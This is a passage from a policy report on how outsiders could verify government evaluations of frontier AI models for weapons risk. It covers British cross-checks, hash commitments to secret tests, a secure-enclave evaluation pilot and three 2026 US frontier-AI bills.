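The public therefore got a second official judgement and a useful clarification, without details that would help an attacker. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive.

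It is harder to say how independent the confirmation was. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, but Martin doesn't report how the centre had checked it. British cryptographers may have worked through the mathematics themselves or relied largely on an American explanation. Whitehouse's statement would be much stronger support for the finding in the first case.

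Britain could probably do something similar for nuclear risk. It has its own weapons scientists, and a 1958 defence agreement lets it exchange nuclear weapons information with the United States, which shares such information with almost nobody else. British specialists could regrade a sample of NNSA's answers, and the British government could then say publicly whether they agreed.

The two countries' close cooperation also limits what a British check could prove. Scientists who have exchanged information for decades may share the same mistakes. Britain also relies on the United States for its submarine-launched missiles, so its officials would be reluctant to contradict NNSA in public. If they would speak up only to agree, their agreement would be weaker evidence, and their silence could mean they disagreed. The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand that Britain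 would publish its answer whatever it was.

### Committing to a test in advance

Reviewers who keep a test secret could change the questions or the threshold after seeing how a model did. They can show that they didn't by using a hash function, a mathematical procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. The process would work like this:

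1. The reviewers put the questions, answer key, grading rules and threshold in one file, and add a long random number.
2. They calculate the file's hash with a standard public function such as SHA-256, which gives 64 characters.
3. They publish the hash, the date and the name of the model they are about to test.
4. They receive the model, run the test and keep the original file.
5. A cleared inspector later recalculates the hash from the file and compares it with the published one.

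If the two hashes match, the inspector can be confident that nobody has changed the file since the hash was published. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses. Without it, someone who suspected what the file contained could hash their guess and see whether the result matched the published one.

The agency could later reveal one question without revealing the others. It would add a separate random number to each question, calculate each question's hash, combine the hashes in pairs until only one was left, and publish that one. If it later declassified one of 1,000 questions, it could prove that the question had been in the original test by releasing it with its random number and about ten intermediate hashes.

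Much weapons red-teaming is improvised, so reviewers may have no complete list of questions to hash beforehand. They could instead publish a hash of each day's conversations, which would make it hard to remove an alarming one later without an inspector noticing.

A matching hash doesn't show that the reviewers ran the test, that the questions were good, or that the grades were correct. An agency could also prepare several tests and mention only the one with the most convenient result. Suppose a model can correctly answer 58% of all the questions that reviewers might ask, and the agency prepares ten random sets of 100. The model's lowest score on the ten sets would typically be about 50%. An agency that wanted the model to look safe could report that score and show an inspector a genuine hash. To prevent this, the agency would have to publish a numbered list of every test it committed to and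 account for each one.

Developers could use hashes to show that reviewers had tested the same model they released. Anthropic could publish a hash of the model's weights before the review, and an inspector with access to its servers could compare it with the hash of the released version. A match would show only that the weights were the same, and the developer could still have changed the filters, tools or standing instructions. If the hashes differed, the inspector would know that the weights had changed but not whether the change mattered.

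The December 2026 discovery could also weaken this method. Officials haven't said which algorithms it affects, so outsiders can't be sure that today's hash functions are safe. As a precaution, an agency could publish two hashes of the same file, made with functions of different designs, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3. Anyone who wanted to swap the file would then need a replacement that matched both.

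### Testing without sharing secrets

A developer may not want reviewers to have its model, and reviewers may not want the developer to see their questions. Both could send their material to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts data so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 pilot by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. It went roughly as follows:

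1. Each side kept its real material on its own server and provided a made-up version in the same format.
2. A researcher used the made-up versions to write the test program, along with rules for who could see the results.
3. Both sides read and approved the program. They could also check a signed report from the enclave's hardware that showed which software it was running.
4. The servers sent the real model and questions to the enclave in encrypted form.
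5. The enclave ran the test, sent the results only to the people named in the rules, deleted what was left and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the material and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest writing and approving the program. The pilot was tiny, though. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's secret questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* announces a test on a much more realistic model.

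In March 2026 the US testing centre signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined to research such methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one reason models or tests may have to stay confidential. The announcement mentions measuring AI's effect on productivity but does not mention nuclear or biological weapons.

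The record may be the most useful part for someone checking the reviewers. Both sides approve the test program before it runs, and the pilot's system also kept a shared log of every action. An inspector could use the log to see whether reviewers had run a test five times and reported only one result.

The method can't prove that the questions were good or that the developer supplied the model it sells. Both sides must also trust the hardware and whoever verifies the signed report, which in the pilot meant Nvidia and Microsoft. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves, and a foreign intelligence service would have strong reasons to attack one that held a leading model and a set of weapons questions. Trask and colleagues warn that, with large models, the timing of messages between chips could also leak information about the model. In the pilot, the researcher could see the model's full architecture,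 which a developer would normally want to hide.

Encryption doesn't make Restricted Data unclassified, so nuclear reviewers couldn't put their most sensitive questions in an ordinary commercial enclave without official approval. Weapons specialists also need to read a model's answers and decide what to ask next, whereas the pilot ran a program that both sides had approved beforehand. Secure enclaves are therefore better suited to short retests with fixed questions than to a full review. To let an inspector check their grades, reviewers would also have to save the answers on a classified system before the enclave deleted them.

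### The bills of late 2026

Congress is considering three major proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would evaluate models | What would limit a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
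| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in replacing company testing with government testing. Its evaluators would examine models before a company used them internally and before it released them. They wouldn't depend on a developer's goodwill for access, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of the current agreements. But they would work inside the companies every day and could become too friendly with the people they were checking. The final say would also belong to a cabinet member whom the president can fire at will. Most of the measures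 wouldn't start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on outside organisations instead. That would separate the testers from the White House, but might leave them dependent on developers for fees. The July 2026 version of FRONTIER partly addressed this by ordering the GAO to report every year on whether the audit industry was staying independent of AI developers. This is the most direct check on the reviewers among the measures described for the three proposals.

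The bills also differ in what companies would have to report. The July version's requirements included model cards, independent audits and incident reports, according to the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that developers would have had 72 hours to report a serious incident. But the new regulator could not have demanded documents, and the bill did not protect employees who reported problems. Trahan has since revised the bill, and some of these details may have changed.

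The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises mandatory incident reporting and more transparency under the SAFE AI Act, with civil penalties for companies that break the rules. Under MONITOR's approval requirement, the public would know that the government had approved any advanced model on the market, but not how well anyone had tested it.

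Hashim and colleagues don't mention classified material in their comparison of the three proposals, and neither do the sponsors of FRONTIER and the SAFE AI Act in their announcements. This is a serious omission for nuclear risk, because a verification organisation without clearances couldn't grade the answers reliably. The Commerce Department couldn't solve the problem alone, because the Energy Department controls access to Restricted Data. A workable law would have to specify when an outside evaluator must bring in NNSA and what NNSA may tell the evaluator.

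Appeals would need similar rules. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer could have challenged an emergency order at a hearing, where the government would have had to prove its case. If the order rested on a classified nuclear finding, the developer would need a lawyer with a security clearance and the right to see the evidence. Otherwise, it could do little more than deny a finding it hadn't been allowed to read.

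Jacobs and Maloy also sponsor the ATOMIC Act, which would have the Energy Department's laboratories test models for nuclear risks. The two bills could fit together, with the Commerce Department responsible for the general system and the Energy Department for the nuclear part. But that would put the laboratories that use commercial models in charge of testing them, and the sponsors haven't said who would check the results.

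An earlier U.S. Senate bill, introduced in 2025, dealt with this more directly. It would have set up classified testing at the Energy Department. The department would also have had to arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and blind evaluations of models, but only "to the extent feasible", so it could have decided for itself how much outside checking to allow.
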